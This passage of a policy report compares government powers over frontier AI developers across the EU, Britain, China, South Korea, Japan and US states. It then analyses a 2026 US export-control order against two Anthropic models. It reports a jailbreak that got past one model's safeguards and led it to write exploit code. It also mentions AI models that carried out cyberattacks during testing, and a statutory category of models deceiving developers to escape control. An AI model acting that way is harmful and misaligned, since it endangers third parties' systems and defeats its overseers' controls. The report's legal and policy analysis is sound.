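The 2026 amendments, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), set out what the Office can do about such a system. During an inspection, its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with police if necessary. The Office can order a company to explain its system and preserve data. It can also order the company to correct a violation, and punish delay with daily payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. The wording of this limit is awkward, but on the most natural reading, a company with €20 billion in annual turnover could owe about €2.7 million a day.

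The inspection powers reach only premises inside the EU, so the Office can inspect an American developer's premises in Dublin but not its laboratory in San Francisco. The Office also has few rules to enforce with these powers so far. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the main requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring and education do not apply until 2 December 2027. Until then, the Office can act mainly on prohibited practices and on duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI.

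### European Union: who else holds power, and how the Act changes

Each EU member state must appoint at least one market surveillance authority, a body that checks products already on sale. These authorities enforce the AI Act's prohibitions and its rules for high-risk systems, as the European Commission explains in *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. They can order most AI systems off their national market but have no direct power over general-purpose models.

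If a national investigation of a high-risk system stalls because the model's developer will not release information, the authority can ask the AI Office to obtain it. The Office then has 30 days to pass on what it considers relevant. An authority can also ask the Office to look into a system that only the Office may supervise. The Office must answer within four months but may refuse. Companies that build on someone else's model can complain about its developer through a channel the Commission opened in July 2026 (*Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026)). National governments keep full control of military, defence and national security uses, which the Act excludes.

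The European Parliament and the Council, where ministers of the member states sit, control the law the Commission applies, but they cannot order it to open or drop a case. The Act lets the Commission change certain provisions by itself, including the 10²⁵ threshold, through measures called delegated acts. Under *Article 97*, either the Parliament or the Council can block such an act within three months, and either can extend that period by three more. Either can also revoke the power at any time, though delegated acts already in force stay valid. Parliament can also force the whole Commission to resign by two-thirds of the votes cast, provided those votes represent a majority of its members.

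To amend the Act itself, the Commission must propose the change, and both Parliament and the Council must approve it. The Council decides by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Four states with more than 35% of the population can therefore block an amendment that all the others support. The three bodies can move quickly when they agree, and they completed the July 2026 amendments within eight months of the November 2025 proposal. Nobody in the EU can cancel the Act just by signing an order, and an election in one member state changes only one vote in the Council.

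The Commission's own resources are easier to change. The preamble to the 2026 regulation calls on the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent technical staff, but a preamble explains a law without creating duties. A Commission that lost interest could let the Office shrink while every article stayed in force.

### Britain: a testing body without legal powers

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no founding statute and cannot compel developers to do anything. Developers give it access to models by agreement, and a developer that refused access or ignored the institute's findings would break no law. Ministers promised in July 2024 to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models but had not done so two years later. The minister in charge could rename the institute or change its work without asking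 Parliament.

UK ministers' strongest specific power over AI companies comes from the National Security and Investment Act 2021. The Act lets the government examine a deal in which someone gains control of a company or asset and, if necessary to protect national security, impose conditions on the deal, block it or unwind it. In 17 sensitive sectors, including AI, a buyer must notify the government before taking more than 25% of a company. If the buyer completes such a deal without approval, the deal is void. The buyer risks a fine of up to 5% of worldwide turnover or £10 million, whichever is higher, and individuals can go to prison for up to five years.

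The government's 2021 definition of the AI sector covers only AI for identifying people, objects and events, for advanced robotics and for cybersecurity, so a company that makes a general chatbot may be outside it. Ministers can still call in a deal in any sector for review, normally within six months of learning of it and no more than five years after it happened.

The Act also covers assets, including source code, algorithms, software and, very probably, model weights. In July 2022 ministers used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company, which shows that the Act can reach a licence without a takeover of the owner. Ministers could probably also stop a British developer from licensing its weights to a foreign buyer. But the Act applies only when there is a deal. A company that trains a dangerous model and sells access to the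 public has not transferred control of anything in the ordinary sense, and it would be a stretch to treat each customer's subscription as the acquisition of an asset.

Under the Export Control Act 2002, ministers can also require licences for exporting sensitive technology. In a grave emergency, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets them make temporary regulations with almost the force of a statute. These lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. The government did not use this power even during the COVID-19 pandemic, and using it against an AI model would be new.

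Existing regulators have stronger everyday powers, each in its own field. The data-protection regulator can demand information, order a company to stop processing personal data and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. It can impose fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue and ask a court to block access to a service. As passed, the Act covers a chatbot only in some cases, such as when it searches the web or lets users share what it produces. The competition authority can fine companies up to 10% of turnover for misleading consumers.

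These fines are larger, relative to turnover, than those in Article 101 of the EU's Act. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might still comply with data-protection and consumer law. None of these regulators has a duty to check for that danger, and the one body equipped to check can do so only with permission.

### China: registration before a service reaches the public

China regulates services more than models. Its main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which supervises online content and data. In July 2023 the CAC issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services with six other bodies, including the ministries responsible for industry, science and the police. The measures took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, sound or video for the public in mainland China, and exempt research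 and internal use.

A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch. Officials interpret this to include any general chatbot. The provider tests its own service and submits the results to the CAC's provincial office, which can run its own tests before the national office decides. A February 2024 technical standard calls for at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, with acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

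In practice this procedure works like a licence, because a company cannot safely launch until the CAC has accepted its filing. The Chinese word for it means "filing", which suggests mere notification. China therefore has a power to block releases in advance that neither the Commission nor any American agency clearly has. However, most of the test questions concern political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and personal rights, so officials learn far more about what a chatbot will say on forbidden subjects than about whether the model could help with a cyberattack.

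Under the Interim Measures, officials can also inspect a service and require the provider to explain its training data and algorithms. They can order corrections and suspend the service if the provider refuses. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies block it. The measures set no fines but refer to other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, which since January 2026 allows fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the most serious violations, though suspension would worry a large company much more.

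Rules on human-like interaction services, such as AI companions, took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that the CAC published in December 2025 required providers to remind users that they were talking to a machine, prompt them to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a person take over when a user spoke of suicide. It also required a security assessment once a service reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. This extends the existing approach, in which duties depend on a service's reach and its influence on the public.

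Other ministries hold related powers. The commerce ministry can require a licence to export technology on its control list. It added personalised recommendation algorithms to that list in 2020. The police ministry can inspect network operators. Communist Party bodies rank above all of them. The Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, sets internet policy, and its office and the CAC are the same organisation under two names. The Party created another commission in 2023 to direct science and technology.

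No statute sets out what these commissions may order, and a company cannot challenge their instructions in court. Chinese leaders can therefore do more to a domestic developer than a list of legal powers would suggest. The written rules are also a poor guide to who decided a particular case, since an order in the CAC's name may have come from higher up.

### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's legislature passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces it. Like the EU's Act, the law uses a computing threshold for the most capable systems, but its threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. The developer of a system above the threshold must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and send the results to the ministry. Companies must also tell users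 when a product relies on generative AI, and large foreign companies must appoint a representative in South Korea.

If the ministry suspects a violation, it can demand documents and send officials to inspect a company's records. It can then order the company to stop or correct the violation. An order to stop violating a safety duty might in some cases mean taking a system offline until the developer has done its risk assessment, but the Act gives the ministry no general power to ban a model because it is dangerous.

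The maximum fine in South Korea is 30 million won, about $20,000, whereas the €20 billion company could owe €600 million in the EU. The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. It can't fine a developer simply for neglecting its risk assessment. It must first find the violation and issue an order, and it can fine the developer only for disobeying that order. The ministry has real legal power, but its effect depends almost entirely on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the government. South Korea's privacy regulator can impose much larger fines, since they are based on turnover, but only for misuse of personal data.

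Under Japan's AI Promotion Act, companies "must" cooperate with government policy, but the Act contains no fines or other penalties for those that do not. Parliament passed it in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. It set up an AI Strategic Headquarters, made up of the whole cabinet and led by the prime minister, to draw up a national plan. The government may study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then give companies guidance and advice. Japan's AI Safety Institute also publishes guidance and works with developers by consent.

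Japanese ministers who wanted to compel a developer would have to use older laws. The Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act lets them require licences for exports of sensitive technology and stop some foreign investments. The privacy regulator can order a company to stop misusing personal data. As in Britain, these powers depend on an export, a deal or personal data, and none lets an official examine a model a company has just trained.

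### Powers on paper in the five jurisdictions

| Law | Who holds the power | What it can compel | Main limits | How a successor can undo its use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union: AI Act | European Commission, through its AI Office; national authorities for most other AI systems | Information, access for evaluation, risk reduction, withdrawal from the EU market; fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | No approval before a model's release; military and national security uses exempt | Open no cases or shrink the AI Office; changing the Act takes the Commission, Parliament and Council |
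| Britain: no statute (UK AISI) | Science department | Nothing; developers consent to tests | No penalties | Reorganise or close the institute |
| Britain: National Security and Investment Act | Cabinet minister | Notification of deals; conditions on them, or their cancellation | Needs a transfer of control over a company or asset | Approve the deals, or vary or revoke the orders; repeal by Parliament |
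| China: generative AI measures and related rules | CAC with several ministries, under Party commissions | Registration before public launch; explanations of data and algorithms; corrections and suspension | Research and internal use exempt; tests focus on content | New rules from the issuing bodies, or a Party instruction |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Ministry of Science and ICT | Risk reports, documents, inspections, orders to end a violation | Maximum fine of 30 million won; fines postponed for at least a year | Issue no orders; raise the threshold by decree; amend the Act in the legislature |
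| Japan: AI Promotion Act | Cabinet, through the AI Strategic Headquarters | Nothing that carries a penalty | Relies on guidance and cooperation | New cabinet plan or guidance; amendment by Parliament |

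## American state laws and the federal attempt to override them

In the United States, the binding laws written specifically for frontier models have so far come from the states. The Constitution gives the federal government a list of powers and leaves the states a general power to protect their residents' health and safety. Governors and state legislatures do not answer to the president, so a change of president does not by itself end a state AI law. Congress can preempt the law, which means overriding it with a federal one, and a court can strike it down if it breaches the Constitution or conflicts with federal law. Federal officials can also make grants conditional on a state repealing its law or no longer enforcing it.

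An executive order cannot do any of this by itself, because it is an instruction to federal agencies. An agency's regulation can sometimes override state law, but only if Congress gave the agency the power to issue it. Much of the argument since December 2025 has been about whether Congress has given any agency such a power over AI.

### What the states have enacted

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Examples include a model helping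 someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from models it uses internally. The Act also protects employees who report dangers.

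California's attorney general enforces SB 53 and can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm ZwillGen. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, while the European Commission can impose fines of up to 3%. An analysis for the California State Assembly shows that legislators amended the bill to reduce the maximum penalty from $10 million and remove contractors from the whistleblower protections.

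California can therefore demand information and impose fines, but SB 53 gives it no power to test or block a model. The developer also writes the framework it has to follow, and can weaken its commitments as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but most of the incidents the term covers involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. If a model broke into another company's computers and hurt nobody, the developer might not have to report it, unless the model had also deceived the developer to get around its controls.

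Two newer California laws concern AI auditors. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. Governor Gavin Newsom had signed both by September 2026, when he ordered state agencies to speed up work on them, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The laws help create a supply of auditors, but a general duty on developers to submit to independent testing was still only a recommendation in November.

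New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and it creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, the last full year of Trump's term.

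State officials can also use laws that don't mention AI. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks that its models had carried out during testing. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the suit as the first by a state over those attacks. The title page of Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. Bonta must win the case to get the court order he wants, which would require OpenAI to test and develop its models safely. SB 53 would not let him demand that much directly.

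### The order of December 2025

The Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the official text of Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025. It leaves every state law in place and directs federal officials to attack those laws by other means:

- The attorney general must set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
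- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list lose access to some federal broadband money, as far as federal law allows.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- The FTC must explain when its ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs.
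- White House advisers must draft a bill for Congress that preempts conflicting state laws but spares those on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and the state's own use of AI.

The order also tells agencies to consider whether they can make other grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws while it receives the money. However, the president has limited power over grants, and a state could challenge new conditions in court.

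The FCC's part is the most direct threat to laws like SB 53, which mostly require disclosure. But the FCC regulates broadcasting, telephones and broadband, and it would have to persuade a court that Congress gave it power over AI developers' safety reports. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that it had adopted such a standard.

### Colorado, Minnesota and Utah

The first big court fight was over a Colorado law, due to take effect on 30 June 2026, on discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and health care. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. The law firm Proskauer thought the department's move was the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order (*Federal Government Intervenes In Case Seeking To Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, 2026).

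National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) sets out the claims. The department argued that the law denied people equal protection by pushing companies to discriminate by race, sex or religion. That argument would do little against SB 53, which has no rules on discrimination. xAI itself argued that Colorado was compelling speech by forcing it to change its chatbot's output and disclose its practices, and that the state was regulating conduct outside its borders. A developer could make similar arguments against frontier laws such as SB 53, which also compels disclosure by companies that serve the whole country.

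No court had answered them by 14 May, when Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed a weaker replacement based on giving people notice. Proskauer noted that state politicians were already trying to amend and delay the law before the lawsuit, so the lawsuit may not have been the cause. Polis had signed the original in 2024, so Colorado abandoned its law without a change of government and before it applied. A later president could disband the task force, but that would not restore the original law.

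In August the Justice Department also backed xAI against a Minnesota ban on AI tools that produce fake nude images, according to Constantin's *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (2026). At the time of the report, a judge was considering whether to suspend the law. At the end of November it was still unclear whether the task force would get a court ruling before Congress passed a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

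The FTC has moved slowly too. The order gave it until March, but its commissioners didn't vote until 1 July, when they agreed 2–0 to seek comment on a proposed statement. The statement, still a proposal in late November, says that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Since *Loper Bright*, a court would decide for itself whether the FTC has that authority. The preemption theory also fits SB 53 poorly, because that law requires companies to publish documents, not to change their models' answers.

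The federal government may have had more success with a letter. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, proposed a law with the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. The letter had no legal force and the bill might have failed anyway, though legislators of the president's party had an obvious reason to heed the White House. Fiefia then beat a sitting senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

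### Preemption in Congress

Only Congress can clearly settle whether federal law overrides state AI laws, and it has been reluctant to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asks for a "minimally burdensome national standard" but has no legal force until Congress acts on it. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft with a three-year ban, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That month 203 lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze.

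The two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers only developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws. States would keep their generally applicable laws, so a suit like Bonta's could probably continue.

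On 19 November Trahan published an outline that changes the bill to "floor preemption", under which federal law would override only weaker state protections. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, and Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. If the bill has not passed when the new Congress begins in January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again.

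### One national rule or many

The industry's main complaint is that companies must follow differing or even conflicting rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, gave the example of laws that require a service to check users' ages while restricting the personal data it could use to do so. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his warning that smaller businesses may leave states where compliance is too hard. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that this figure depends on the group's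 own assumptions.

These arguments are weaker for frontier laws than for AI laws in general. SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which can afford lawyers, and the states have largely copied each other's thresholds. The remaining differences are mostly in deadlines and audits.

A better argument for a national rule is that California's voters are in effect choosing safety rules for models used everywhere. States also lack the federal government's intelligence about foreign weapons programmes and hackers. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states.

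One argument for state laws is that states act when Congress does not and can try out different rules. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them. The states' independence can also help regulation survive a change of government. If Congress replaced all state frontier laws with one federal law enforced by the Commerce Department, a president who disliked the law could tell the department to bring no cases, and the states could not step in. If the federal law set only minimum requirements, California could still enforce its own stricter law. But companies would then face the multiple sets of rules they hoped to escape, and courts would have to decide which state laws count as more protective.

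### What new governors can undo

Democrats took six governorships from Republicans in November 2026, along with the attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. A new governor can revoke a predecessor's executive orders, replace agency heads and propose smaller budgets for enforcement, but cannot repeal a statute without the legislature. Most states elect their attorney general separately, so a governor usually cannot order a lawsuit or have one dropped.

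In California, Xavier Becerra succeeds Newsom, a fellow Democrat, in January 2027. He inherits SB 53, SB 813 and AB 1405 as statutes, but Newsom's more ambitious plans are much easier to drop because none of them is law. In November, Newsom's administration published recommendations that would let officials order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model, have the state license auditors, cut the reporting deadline for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and allow limits on using AI to design AI. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists these and others. On 1 December, Newsom said he would issue an order the following week so that agencies could prepare for bills based on the recommendations, but Becerra could revoke it as soon as he takes office.

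He seems unlikely to. In September neither he nor his Republican opponent would commit to Newsom's AI safety guidelines (CalMatters, *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines*, 2026). After winning, though, Becerra called the November report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to seek "real shutdown authority" (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws*, 2026). He may also decide whether to call a special session, which would let new laws take effect sooner.

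A California shutdown law would fill a gap in federal powers, but it would also give developers a stronger reason to sue than SB 53 does, because a state order could make a model unavailable to customers in all fifty states.

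## The export-control order that took two models offline in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreigners from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. National Law Review (2026) describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. Five months later, California officials proposed a shutdown power of their own.

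### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but with different safeguards. Fable 5 was released to the public and refused most cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions, and Anthropic intended it only for vetted organisations that would use it to find and fix software weaknesses. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it.

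At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The company needed a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States and was to last until the department sent another letter. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane.

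Anthropic complied and protested on the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that Lutnick had given no details of the danger. It argued that a narrow flaw should not lead to the recall of a product available to hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard, applied to every developer, would stop nearly all new releases. It wrote that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set by statute. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a similar argument in an essay earlier that month.

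### Eighteen days of negotiation

Anthropic's technical staff began talks with officials at once, meeting them almost every day and going to the Commerce Department in person on Monday 15 June. By then, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from large firms such as Nvidia and Adobe, had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei stayed in the background. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that people familiar with the talks thought this arrangement reduced the friction.

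On 26 June Lutnick made a first concession by letting Anthropic again provide Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change it at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The version with fewer safeguards came back first, while the public version stayed offline. That sequence makes sense if officials cared most about who the users were. The arrangement also gave the government a power to restrict users that no statute on AI grants it.

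Foreign governments and companies had no part in these talks, and European officials complained about depending on decisions in Washington. The order also affected OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. On the day of the partial release, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners at the administration's request.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. He based the withdrawal on a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users, and on Anthropic's commitments to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. The precise terms are not public. Commerce kept the right to demand a licence again "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".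 Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that the withdrawal letter contains no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

Anthropic made more detailed promises in public. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it offered government testers early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff to help them and computing power for their research. These pledges are harder to abandon than most, because Commerce has reserved the right to impose another licence requirement if Anthropic breaks a commitment. But they bind only Anthropic, so other developers learned little about what would keep their own models on the market.

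### Two accounts of the vulnerability

Both sides broadly agree on what went wrong. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software weaknesses and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The two sides disagree about how much this mattered and how Anthropic reacted when officials raised it.

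David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the fullest version of the government's side, which Rozenshtein (2026) summarises in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that the jailbreak gave users something close to a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official also blamed the order on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns. Suspected Chinese access to Mythos may have been a further motive. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* covers a report that officials had this suspicion, but the report had a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the matter.

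Anthropic says the jailbreak exposed only work that defenders do every day. It tested at least eight other models, including some of its own older and smaller ones, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration of an attack. It nevertheless trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. As a result, Fable 5 now refuses harmless programming requests more often.

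Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but the cybersecurity experts' letter gives its view some independent support. The government has not published its evidence. It is harder to judge whether officials had asked for a fix before they sent their letter. Sacks says they had, but Anthropic's statement of 12 June calls the order a misunderstanding and mentions no such request.

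The two sides may also have been answering different questions. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer 2026) distinguishes two reasons for controlling a model. One is that it gives an adversary something existing tools do not, and on that test Anthropic's comparisons are close to a complete defence. The other is that it has a sensitive capability, regardless of what other models can do. Hoefer takes the second reason seriously because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. But it could apply to almost every frontier model, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict others with similar cyber skills. This selective treatment is difficult to defend for either reason, unless officials believed that the jailbreak might unlock the stronger capabilities that Fable 5 shared with Mythos 5.

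### The legal theory

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, 15 CFR 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, lets the Bureau of Industry and Security tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second, 50 USC 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the second power before.

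The first provision is about particular countries, but the order covered everyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, so a Canadian programmer needed a licence just as a Russian intelligence officer did. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds. The government could answer that a narrower ban would be easy to evade because intelligence services use front companies in third countries. That worry is reasonable, but it would justify a worldwide licence for almost any useful product.

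The larger question is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Under the regulations, a company exports an item when it sends it out of the country. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts, and is called a deemed export. If a chip company in Texas shows restricted designs to an engineer from India, for example, the law treats it as having exported them to India.

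A foreign researcher at Anthropic who works directly with the model's weights fits this rule fairly well, but a customer doesn't. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the most detailed legal analysis of the order, points out that users send questions and receive answers but never see the weights, architecture or source code. When the bureau revised its rules in 2016, it explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because such access does not reveal the technology.

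The bureau had also told companies, in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that these opinions were still on the bureau's website in late June. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Its supporters presumably thought the bureau lacked that power, but the bill is weaker evidence than the bureau's own opinions, because legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt.

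Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could also have invoked the exemption for widely available software. That argument looks less promising because Anthropic had never let the public download Fable 5, though many people had used it.

A control on the weights alone would have been easier to defend legally, but it would not have affected ordinary customers, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. It would mainly have kept the company's foreign researchers from accessing the model, and Rozenshtein observes that these might include people needed to fix the flaw.

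### Distillation and dangerous answers

The government's best reply to the point about customers is distillation, in which a laboratory asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The laboratory can gain some of the original's abilities without seeing the weights, so one might argue that giving customers access slowly releases the technology. Anthropic would find it hard to dismiss this danger, since it has often accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of distillation.

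Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. A skilled engineer can, with much effort, partly reconstruct the source from the object code, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export. By the same reasoning, access to a model probably doesn't count as a release just because someone could distill the model.

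The comparison works best for foreigners inside the United States, because a company that sends object code abroad may still be exporting software. For customers abroad, the simpler argument is that Anthropic sends them text and keeps the program. Distillation also takes a very large number of questions, so the risk of it is a good reason to limit and monitor heavy users, but a poor reason to cut off a foreign employee who asks for help with a spreadsheet.

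Rozenshtein also suggests that some of a model's answers may themselves be controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and software for cyberattacks can be a controlled item. If Fable 5 explained to a foreign user how to build such software, the explanation might be an export. This theory avoids the argument about release, because the user plainly receives the answer.

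It doesn't match the order Lutnick wrote, though. He restricted the models as a whole and did not say which controlled items their answers would help anyone make. Most answers have nothing to do with weapons, and an answer the model has not yet written is at most potential access. To defend a complete ban on this basis, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters let too many dangerous answers through, which is what the two sides dispute. An order against specified kinds of answers would have been easier to justify but harder to enforce.

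The government might also have used sanctions law. The Treasury already uses the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to forbid Americans to supply certain cloud services to Russia. But that Act's exemption for informational materials might cover a model's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter. Harvard Law Review calls sanctions law an even shakier basis than the one Lutnick chose. Rozenshtein, however, who wrote before the text of the letter was public, found the government's export-law theory plausible on its face. Based on the published arguments, a court would probably have found the ban on customers harder to uphold than the ban on foreign employees who handled the weights.

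### Who assessed the risk

On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions and asked for answers by 26 June. One of the four was Jay Obernolte, the sponsor of the bill to write the government's testing centre into law. In the letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked for the evidence of a military-intelligence risk and whether other models had the same capability. They also asked whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when access could resume. They understood the section of the Act containing the emerging-technology provision to require consultation between departments and public notice before Commerce identifies a technology for control, and they asked whether Lutnick had done either.

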